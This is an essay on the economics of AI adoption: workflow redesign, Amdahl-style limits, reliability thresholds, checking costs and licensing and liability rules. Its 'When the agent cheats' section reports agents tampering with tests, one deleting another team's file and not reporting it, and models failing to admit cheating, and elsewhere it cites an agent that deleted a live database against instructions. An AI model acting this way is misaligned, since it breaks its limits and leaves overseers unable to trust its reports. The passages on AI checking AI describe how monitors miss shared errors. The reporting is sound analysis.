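The insurer earns $10 million a year if it both buys the agents and redesigns the work, but loses money if it does only one. Without the redesign, it pays $5 million for the agents and saves just $3 million, because handlers still go through every claim. Without the agents, simple claims pile up because the handlers have moved to difficult ones.

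The AI company collects its $5 million either way, unless a manager sees only the $2 million loss and cancels the project. These numbers don't fit every use of AI. Coding agents, for example, probably save more than they cost even in the old workflow. If the insurer's agents saved $6 million in its old workflow, it could buy them first and reorganize later.

Studies of earlier computers support the general pattern. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) found that computers, reorganized workplaces and new products complemented one another at US firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that firms in the top half for both computer investment and decentralized decision-making were 5 percent more productive than firms in the top half for only one. *The Extroverted Firm* (Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 2011) added a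 third practice, close attention to information from outside the firm, and found that firms with only one or two of the three were no more productive than firms with none.

Good managers may simply be more likely to adopt every useful practice. Tambe and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by using barriers to organizational change that affected some firms more than others, and got similar results. Their finding also suggests how a firm can lose money on a partial change, by paying for it without becoming more productive.

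### The part of the job that AI can't do

If AI does 80 percent of a job ten times faster and a person does the rest at the old speed, a job that took 100 hours will take 28 (20 for the person and 8 for the AI), which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI worked instantly, the person would still need 20 hours, so the job could go at most five times faster.

| Share of the job AI can do | Whole job if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster | If AI is instant |
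|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times faster | 16.8 times | 20 times |

During a takeoff, AI that gets much faster at tasks it can already do will add little to what a firm can save. If AI does 80 percent of a job, going from 10 to 100 times faster than a worker speeds up the whole job by only a third. Extending AI to 95 percent of the job, while it stays 10 times faster, almost doubles the speed of the whole job. But the firm then has to hand over new tasks, which may mean redesigning the work again. Any time people spend checking the AI's output adds to the part of the job that doesn't speed up.

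Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job only so far, because the other parts take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Amodei used the term to describe Anthropic's own work. He said AI was writing at least 90 percent of the lines of code there, but estimated that coding models sped up work overall by only 15 to 20 percent. Engineers also test features, set up computers and write memos. He considered a 90 percent fall in demand for engineers a much later stage than AI writing 90 percent of the code.

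At 3.6 times the old speed, 140 people could settle the claims that now take 500. But the insurer saves the wages of the other 360 only if it can combine the remaining fifth of each of the 500 jobs into 140 full ones. This is harder if each handler specializes in certain customers or kinds of accident.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a sequence of steps and finds that the gains from AI also depend on how the steps suited to AI are arranged. If eight of an insurance claim's ten steps suit AI and come one after another, a handler passes the claim to the agent once. If steps for people fall between them, the claim may wait for a handler several times. The insurer could reduce the waiting by reordering the steps, but it would have to redesign the work again.

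### When one weak task spoils the rest

Reliability, like time, is a limit. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) models production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the product. The name comes from the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Imas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*). The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so if workers do each of ten tasks correctly 99 percent of the time, the whole product is right about 90 percent of the time. If AI takes over one task and gets it right only half the time, the product is right about 46 percent of the time.

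*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes how much the firm gains from automating the next.

For example, a consultant has 12 hours to write a report in four parts. The quality of each part equals the number of hours the consultant spends on it, and the report is worth $10 times the product of the four qualities. AI can write any part at a quality of 3 for $1,200.

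| Parts written by AI | Consultant's hours on each remaining part | Value of the report | Cost of AI | Value after paying for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $810 | $0 | $810 |
| 1 | 4 | $1,920 | $1,200 | $720 |
| 2 | 6 | $3,240 | $2,400 | $840 |
| 3 | 12 | $3,240 | $3,600 | −$360 |

The firm should use AI for two parts or for none. It buys nothing at any price above $1,215 a part, but just below that price it buys two parts and spends about $2,430 a report. A small price cut or improvement in quality can therefore cause a large jump in AI revenue. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that firms may have to automate several tasks together even if the machines improve smoothly.

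They also find that partial automation can raise workers' pay, because better work on the automated tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans uses this finding to interpret Amodei's May 2026 remark that if AI does 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent." A lawyer freed from reviewing documents might spend more time on strategy and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers. If clients want much more of the improved service, the firm could buy a lot of AI without cutting its staff.

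### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An insurer's claims handlers may know which repair shops inflate their bills, even though no manual lists those shops. AI agents can't use that knowledge until somebody writes it down or the agents learn it on the job.

Patel told Amodei that his video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. He thought language models might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he still hired people because they improved with feedback in a way the models didn't. He thought AI advanced so quickly in programming because the existing code contains much of what a new programmer has to learn. Few other jobs have such a complete written record.

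Amodei replied that an AI could read past interviews, study earlier edits and ask the staff questions. Models can already read about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, an amount that would take a person days or weeks. Amodei guessed that within one to three years AI would match an editor with six months' experience. But it would first have to become reliable at operating a computer, which Amodei called one of the things "actually blocking deployment". If so, part of the delay comes from what AI can't yet do, as Patel argues, and better models would shorten it.

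Firms can help by recording how their staff make decisions. This takes time, and experienced employees may be reluctant to write down the knowledge that makes them hard to replace.

### Firms that had already gone digital

Earlier investment in technology seems to make AI easier to adopt. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) used nearly all US online job postings to test whether firms that took up remote work during the pandemic later adopted more generative AI. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's postings that offered remote work in 2021–2022 raised the share that mentioned generative AI in 2023–2024 by 0.4 points. The increase was 0.7 points when Schubert compared occupations within the same firm.

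Firms that like new technology might adopt both remote work and generative AI, so Schubert looked for firms under outside pressure to offer remote work. Some competed for staff with employers that were likely to offer it, and others recruited in places with long commutes. Both methods gave similar results. Remote work led firms to hire more technical and managerial staff, and executives told investors that it had also led them to spend on data systems, cloud computing and security, which generative AI needs too.

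The effect was stronger at firms that later ordered employees back to the office. Schubert suggests that these firms had found remote work unproductive and used AI to make up for it. Remote work may therefore have encouraged AI adoption partly by creating problems for AI to solve. Job postings are also better evidence of what firms planned than of what they did, and the sample ends in September 2024, before firms gave agents large amounts of work.

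A firm that already has its records in the cloud and clear access rules has less left to change than a firm that hasn't started. If a takeoff lasts months, most early AI labor revenue will probably come from firms that made these investments years before.

### Engineers sent by AI companies

In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a majority-owned venture that sends engineers to work inside customers' organizations (OpenAI, 2026). The venture started with more than $4 billion from 19 investment and consulting firms, and OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The venture's engineers first look for the work where AI would be most valuable. They then choose a few workflows with the customer's managers, connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and software, and build and test the new system.

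Anthropic is setting up a $1.5 billion venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026). Private equity firms own many midsized companies that lack the expertise to introduce AI themselves. One agreement with an owner can give an AI developer access to dozens of customers, and the owner can press those companies' managers to reorganize.

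OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that customers "need help going from pilot to production". The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* (2026) goes further, arguing that model performance is no longer the bottleneck. This claim contradicts Amodei's remark three months earlier about computer use, and AI companies have an interest in blaming slow adoption on something other than their models. But investors would be unlikely to put billions into these ventures if they thought integration was easy.

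OpenAI's announcement names Tesco and Virgin Atlantic among Tomoro's customers but doesn't report how long those projects took or how much they saved. If a team of five takes roughly six months to redesign a workflow, 150 people can finish 60 workflows a year, while OpenAI's partners have stakes in more than 2,000 businesses. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, $4 billion would pay for 2,000 engineers for five years, and they could finish 800 workflows a year. If customers then spent $5 million a year on AI for each workflow, each year's projects would add $4 billion of annual revenue, or about 3 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate in October 2026. To speed up adoption across the economy, the engineers would have to develop methods that other firms could copy, or AI would have to do most of the engineers' work.

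### How far AI can do the integration itself

Amodei gave the example of a company that has to change its old software for checking new code before it can use an AI agent. The agent can rewrite that software, but somebody has to tell it to, and that takes time. More capable agents could find such problems themselves, fill in security forms, and work out how an old database is organized.

The harder steps to speed up are those that need a person's approval, such as setting a budget, granting access to the payment system or cutting jobs. Some of these decisions also carry legal duties. A new firm built around AI avoids many of these steps because it has no old systems or staff to reorganize.

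The arithmetic of the 80 percent job applies here too. Suppose a firm needs 18 months to introduce AI: 12 months of technical work and paperwork, and 6 months of waiting for decisions. If AI does the technical work and paperwork ten times faster, the whole process takes 7.2 months (1.2 + 6), which is still longer than a six-month takeoff. If managers also decide twice as fast, it takes 4.2 months.

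Once AI can do the technical work, most of the remaining delay depends on how quickly people make decisions. At the hospitals, this meant waiting for one employee to return from vacation. A company that sees a competitor cutting costs has more reason to hurry, and some of Anthropic's customers have already shortened their purchasing process for Claude Code.

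## How reliable must AI be before it is cheaper than a worker?

How reliable AI must be depends mostly on what a mistake costs. An AI that makes twice as many undetected mistakes as a worker can still be cheaper for sorting customer emails, but not for approving large payments. The best-known tests measure which tasks AI completes 50 or 80 percent of the time, whereas a firm may need 98 percent or more before it can do without the worker. Until AI reaches that level, the firm has to pay people to check the AI's work, which can cost more than the AI itself.

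### The replacement condition

For any one task, AI is cheaper than a worker if:

price of AI + cost of checking + (AI error rate × cost of an error) < wage cost + (human error rate × cost of an error)

The error rates count only mistakes that nobody catches in time.

Suppose AI does a task for $2, checking the result takes $10 of someone's time, and a worker would cost $50. Undetected errors remain in 2 percent of the AI's tasks and 1 percent of the worker's. If an error costs $1,000, the AI costs $32 per task in total ($2 + $10 + $20) and the worker costs $60. If an error costs $10,000, the AI costs $212 and the worker $150. Before counting errors, the AI saves $38 per task, but it causes one extra error in every 100 tasks, so it is cheaper only when an error costs less than $3,800.

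The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | AI is cheaper if an error costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | $3,800 |
| The AI is free | $4,000 |
| Checking costs $5 | $4,300 |
| AI error rate falls to 1.5% | $7,600 |
| AI error rate falls to 1.1% | $38,000 |
| AI error rate falls to 1% | any amount |

A small gain in reliability lets AI win much more work, while cutting its price to zero barely helps. Greater reliability also lets the seller charge more. If an error costs $3,000, the firm will pay at most $10 for the AI in the original example, but up to $40 for an AI that makes no more errors than the worker. The company with the most reliable model could therefore win more tasks and earn more from each one, at least until its competitors catch up.

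The firm also has to decide whether to check the AI's work. Suppose the AI gets 10 percent of tasks wrong and the checker catches four errors out of five, which leaves the 2 percent error rate in the example. At $10 per task, checking 100 tasks costs $1,000 and prevents 8 errors, so it saves money only if an error costs more than $125. The cheapest choice is therefore the AI alone when an error costs less than $125, the AI with a checker when an error costs between $125 and $3,800, and the worker when an error costs more than that.

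The condition assumes that an AI's error costs as much as a worker's. It could cost much more, because a firm may use one model for thousands of tasks before anybody notices that it always makes the same mistake. The firm will also count only the costs it bears, so whether AI is cheaper than a worker depends on who is legally responsible for an error.

### How errors build up over many steps

The multiplication in the O-ring model also applies to the steps of a single task. If an agent handling an insurance claim gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never repairs a mistake, it will complete all the steps of a 20-step claim correctly 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰).

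| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

An agent is more reliable if it can fix its own mistakes. It may notice, for example, that its program doesn't run and correct it before anyone else sees it. If it makes mistakes on 1 percent of steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1 percent of steps contain a lasting mistake, and it completes 20 steps without one 98 percent of the time.

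Recovery works only if the agent notices the mistake and can still undo it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Programmers usually keep old versions of their code, but a firm can't always take back a payment or an email to a customer. An agent can therefore be reliable enough for one job but far too unreliable for another of the same length.

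### Task lengths at 50 and 80 percent success

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to finish it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent attempts more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, six times each. METR then fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time (its 50 percent horizon) or four times out of five (its 80 percent horizon).

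*tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025), reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. If GPT-5 had run the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80 percent horizon would have been about 44 minutes. It was shorter because the risk varied a lot between tasks. On tasks that took experts 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could have safely given it those, even though its average success rate was about half.

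The gap between the two horizons can be used to estimate roughly how long it takes AI to become reliable. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 5.5 times its 80 percent horizon, or about two and a half doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. At that pace, AI would reach 80 percent success on tasks of a given length about ten months after reaching 50 percent. If the same curve holds, reaching the 98 percent in the example would take another four or five doublings, for a total of more than two years. If a takeoff shortened each doubling to a month, the total would still be about seven months.

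The 98 percent figure is much less reliable than the others. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates, because it would need many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A curve that treats every doubling of length as an equal increase in difficulty therefore fits poorly in that range. METR (2026) also expects errors in the estimated task lengths to make 80 percent horizons look too short and the strongest models' 50 percent horizons look too long, which would exaggerate the gap between the two.

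Newer models have much longer horizons, but METR's tasks can no longer measure them well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates of how fast horizons grow are more dependable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every assumption tried, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

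Ordinary work is also harder to do reliably than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and definitions of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an extrapolated horizon of 10 hours would have a horizon of about 18 minutes on real work. Part of the difference may come from how Naam extrapolated and how each company measured its own work. But METR finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, so some gap is likely even with perfect measurements.

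### Can a firm tell which tasks will go wrong?

A checker who knew which tenth of the AI's work was wrong could ignore the rest. Rabanser and colleagues tested how close agents come to making this possible. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks: 165 research and problem-solving tasks that require browsing the web and using files, and 26 simulated conversations with airline customers. Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were.

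Over the two years, reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the more open-ended tasks. Agents handled technical faults well, but some failed when the same request was worded differently. In customer service, their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues define reliability separately from accuracy, so these results don't show that agents make as many errors as they did in 2024. On their consistency measure, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five. An agent that succeeds on four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. A more accurate agent can therefore score badly if its remaining failures are random.

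Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right, but this doesn't help a checker much. An agent that gets 90 percent of tasks right can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 90 percent confidence on every task, without showing which ones it got wrong. Agents got better at separating right from wrong answers in customer service, but not on the open-ended tasks. If they could do this well, the firm in the example might check only the most doubtful fifth of tasks, which would cut the average cost of checking from $10 to $2 per task.

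The study covers only two benchmarks, and its newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which their developers have since replaced. Still, it supports the conclusion that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time may be useful as an assistant but too unreliable to replace a person.

### When the agent cheats

Some failures are particularly hard to catch because the work looks finished. For example, an agent might tamper with a test instead of fixing the program. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often such failures occur in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios use 11 software environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

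The table combines Gray Swan's December 2026 figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
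| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Firms may see different rates, because their tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. But even the lower rates could matter. If the agent in the earlier example cheated on 0.8 percent of tasks and the checker missed every case, its undetected error rate would rise from 2 to 2.8 percent. It would then be cheaper than the worker only if an error cost less than about $2,100. At a 4.1 percent cheating rate, the limit would be about $750.

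More capable models won't necessarily cheat less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that more capable models were no more or less likely to cheat, and that the researchers blamed training methods. The wide spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating by training models not to cheat.

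### Why checking is cheap in programming

Programmers built cheap ways to check their work long before AI could write code. Automated tests can run in minutes, and a team can restore the previous version if a change causes trouble. This helps explain why firms gave agents so much programming before they trusted them to work alone.

A lawyer checking an AI's memo may have to repeat much of the research to find out whether the AI missed an important case. Managers may not learn for years whether a business strategy was any good, and even then they can't be sure how another strategy would have done.

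Cheap checking also helps AI companies train better models. Newsroom America describes how reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, has raised performance in programming and mathematics because computers can check the answers. The same method is harder to use for choosing a research direction. AI is therefore often less reliable at work that is expensive to check, so that work also needs more checking.

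In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its evaluations (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even in programming, people still have to review much of the code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers. The number of accepted code changes rose by 98 percent and review time rose by 91 percent, but companies delivered no more software. Total review time almost quadrupled if the 91 percent is the increase per change, but if it is the increase in the total, each change took about as long to review as before. The paper's sources run only to April 2026, and many of them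 describe older tools, so current agents' code may take less work to review.

The more AI produces at once, the harder it is to check. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that Google hadn't released the code, the logs or the prompt, which was thousands of lines long. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the code the agents had copied. A customer would get the code, but carefully reviewing an operating system could easily cost many times $917.

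Economists such as Christian Catalini argue that verification becomes the scarce input once AI makes the work cheap. In the original example, a checker who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each task, so checking accounts for $10 of the $12 the firm spends per task. If the AI's price fell from $2 to 2 cents, the total would fall only to $10.02. Each checker can check 48 tasks in an eight-hour day, so a firm with 100 checkers can use AI for at most 4,800 checked tasks a day. At $2 each, those tasks earn the AI company $9,600, while the checkers earn $48,000. To buy more AI work, the firm has to find more checkers, check less of the work or have AI do the checking.

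### Can AI check AI?

Using AI to check AI is already common. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and several people then review those runs. Google's operating-system project included an agent that looked for cheating by the other agents.

Using AI to check AI works well if the checkers make different mistakes from the AI they check. Suppose each check costs $2 and catches 80 percent of the remaining errors. If the error rate starts at 10 percent, one check cuts it to 2 percent, two to 0.4 percent and three to 0.08 percent. After two checks, the AI is more reliable than the worker and costs only $6.

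But a second AI trained on similar data may misunderstand an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the first. In the table's last two columns, 3 of the 10 percentage points of error come from such shared causes, and every AI checker misses them.

| AI checks | Cost per task | Errors left, none shared | AI cheaper if an error costs less than | Errors left, some shared | AI cheaper if an error costs less than |
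|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 | 10% | $530 | 10% | $530 |
| 1 | $4 | 2% | $4,600 | 4.4% | $1,350 |
| 2 | $6 | 0.4% | any amount | 3.3% | $1,930 |
| 3 | $8 | 0.08% | any amount | 3.1% | $2,040 |

If the checkers share errors, the rate never falls below 3 percent, however many checks the firm buys. The firm may not know whether they do, because three AI checkers that agree look equally convincing whether they are right or have all missed the same mistake. Somebody therefore has to compare a sample of their verdicts with the truth.

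The evidence so far is mostly about models judging their own work. CyberScoop reports that the models in AISI's tests often failed to acknowledge that they had cheated. When users challenged them, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. A separate model with different training might do better, particularly if it can run the code or look up the original documents instead of only reading the first AI's answer. People share errors too. For example, a manager may miss mistakes in a report because he is as tired as the employee who wrote it.

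AI checking would also increase AI companies' revenue. In the example, a firm that replaces its human checker with two AI checks pays $6 for AI instead of $2, and its total cost falls from $12 to $6. If shared errors are rare, AI companies can earn revenue from replacing both the worker and the checker.

### Does demand jump when AI becomes reliable enough?

If a kind of task has a known cost of error, a firm buys no AI for it until the error rate falls far enough to make AI cheaper than a worker, then uses AI for every task of that kind. Demand across the economy can still rise smoothly, because errors cost more in some kinds of work than in others.

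The next table compares two imaginary economies, each with four million tasks a year. In the first, an error costs $500, $3,000, $10,000 or $100,000, with a million tasks at each level. In the second, every error costs $10,000. The other numbers are the same as in the original example.

| AI error rate | AI revenue, varied error costs | AI revenue, same error cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 million | $0 |
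| 2% | $4 million | $0 |
| 1.3% | $6 million | $8 million |
| 1% | $8 million | $8 million |

In the varied economy, an investor could learn something about future revenue from past growth. In the other economy, revenue would stay at zero while AI improved greatly, then reach its maximum after a small further improvement in AI.

The variety of tasks in the economy favors the smooth pattern, but several things make jumps more likely within a particular kind of work. Errors compound, so cutting the error rate per step from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37 to 90 percent. If tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, as Fithian's result suggests, a small improvement could make all of them reliable at about the same time. Firms may also set minimum standards. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could require a certain level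 of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into normal use. The surge in revenue from coding agents in early 2026 looks like such a jump.

Labor savings and AI use may jump most when AI becomes reliable enough that firms stop checking every task. Until then, the time people spend checking limits how much labor a firm can save, and the number of checkers limits how much AI it can use.

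However, a firm needs evidence that errors are rare before it can safely stop checking. If it examines 300 tasks and finds no errors, it can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. At $10 per check, this would cost $3,000, and an office could do it in days. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the firm would have to check about 30,000 tasks and find no errors, which would cost $300,000. Some errors also take months to appear. A badly worded exclusion in an insurance policy can go unnoticed until a customer makes a claim, and during a takeoff the insurer may by then have replaced its AI model several times.

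## Where do law, licensing and liability keep a human in the job?

Law reserves some tasks in medicine, legal practice and a few other fields for qualified people, and those rules could easily outlast a takeoff of a few months. Most office work has no such rules, and the law mainly makes firms pay for their AI's mistakes and slows layoffs. In breast screening, one of the hardest cases, a Swedish trial found that AI could cut radiologists' reading workload by almost half, but England has only just begun its own three-year trial.

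### Work reserved for licensed people

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy. Only a licensed professional may treat patients there, and a company that offers therapy by chatbot can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and, if the patient agrees, session notes. A clinic could therefore use AI for its paperwork now, but the law would still require a human to provide the therapy, however good the AI becomes.

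Other licenses let AI do the work as long as a professional takes responsibility for it. AI may write a legal brief, for example, but a lawyer still has to check it. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were invented.

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a little over a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational license, and they typically earn about a third more than other workers. They therefore earn just over a quarter of US wages. Licensing protects a smaller share from AI, because most licensed jobs include tasks that don't legally require a license. Many license holders, such as nurses and electricians, also do physical work that software couldn't take over even if no license were required.

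### Rules that require oversight

Suppose a European bank wants AI to decide on loans. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has restricted fully automated decisions of this kind since 2018. The bank may use them if, for example, the applicant explicitly consents, but it must let applicants contest the result and have a person review it. If the AI refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applications and a tenth of the refused applicants object, loan officers have to review 300 cases instead of 10,000, so the bank still needs a few loan officers but can automate the rest of the work.

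The EU's AI Act will require firms that use AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring, education and credit, to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, where two people usually have to confirm a match. The insurer's car claims from the earlier example aren't on the high-risk list.

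Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. A six-month takeoff that began today would be over before either date. The technical standards that would give companies a simple way to show they comply are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

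Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption could slow adoption during a later takeoff, because a bank that replaced its old model with a far better one might have to meet every requirement first.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but it has rules for particular industries. Lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons, whether or not the lender used AI. States have added their own rules, such as California's requirement that a licensed clinician make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

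Nobody seems to have measured the share of wages that oversight rules affect, partly because the rules cover uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, rather than whole occupations. As a rough indication of scale, human resources specialists and loan officers together make up less than 1 percent of US employees.

### Who pays for the AI's mistakes

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after the trip. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

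The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it applies the ordinary principle that a firm is responsible for what it tells its customers. It also shows why liability won't keep many people in customer service. If one chat in 10,000 led to such an award, these awards would cost the airline about 8 cents a chat. If one mammogram in 10,000 led to a $1 million payment, liability would cost $100 a scan, probably more than the reading itself. But radiologists miss cancers too, so using AI would raise a hospital's liability costs only if it led to more claims or larger awards than radiologists do.

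Liability can also reach the company that supplies the AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening software. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim. Neither ruling settled whether the software discriminates.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective software placed on the market from December 9, 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. When the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court must presume one if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. A firm that substantially modifies the AI without the manufacturer's involvement can count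 as the manufacturer.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, or for damage to property or data that isn't purely professional. A company that loses money because an AI agent paid the wrong supplier has to rely on its contract with the AI company, which usually offers little. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but in most cases limited each AI company's liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Under that limit, a firm that spends $200,000 a year on AI and suffers a $5 million loss would bear at least $4.8 million of it, unless it had negotiated better terms or bought insurance.

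Some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover executives and professional services. But the startup Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover in 2025 for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected.

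Insurers worry most about many customers having the same loss at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130. If every firm uses the same model and a single flaw would cause the loss at all of them, there is a 1 percent chance of 10,000 claims, totaling $10 billion. The average yearly cost is $100 million either way, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case and will charge for it. During a takeoff, the insurer would also have no claims history for the newest models.

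Liability in principle affects all wages, because any worker can make a costly mistake, but it should delay AI most where a single error can injure someone or lose a large sum.

### Notice periods and layoffs

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example needs only 140 of its 500 claims handlers after redesigning the work. US federal law requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a layoff this large at one site. If the 360 handlers earn $80,000 each, the notice period costs $4.7 million in wages, compared with savings of $28.8 million a year before paying for the AI. The delay is short, and the insurer can avoid it by paying, because an employer that gives no notice owes up to 60 days' pay.

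The rule is weak, though it covers firms with 100 or more employees, which employ roughly two-thirds of US private-sector workers. German law is stricter. Notice periods rise to seven months for employees with 20 years of service, and the employer may first have to negotiate with a works council, which represents the staff.

These rules delay wage savings more than they delay AI revenue, because the insurer can start paying for AI while its handlers work out their notice. Cutting staff without layoffs would take much longer. If 15 percent of the remaining handlers left each year and the insurer replaced none of them, it would need almost eight years to get from 500 handlers to 140.

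### Breast screening after the Swedish trial

Many European screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram. European guidelines recommend this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026), and Germany's program requires it, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Most scans show no cancer, so the second reading seems like an obvious task to give to AI.

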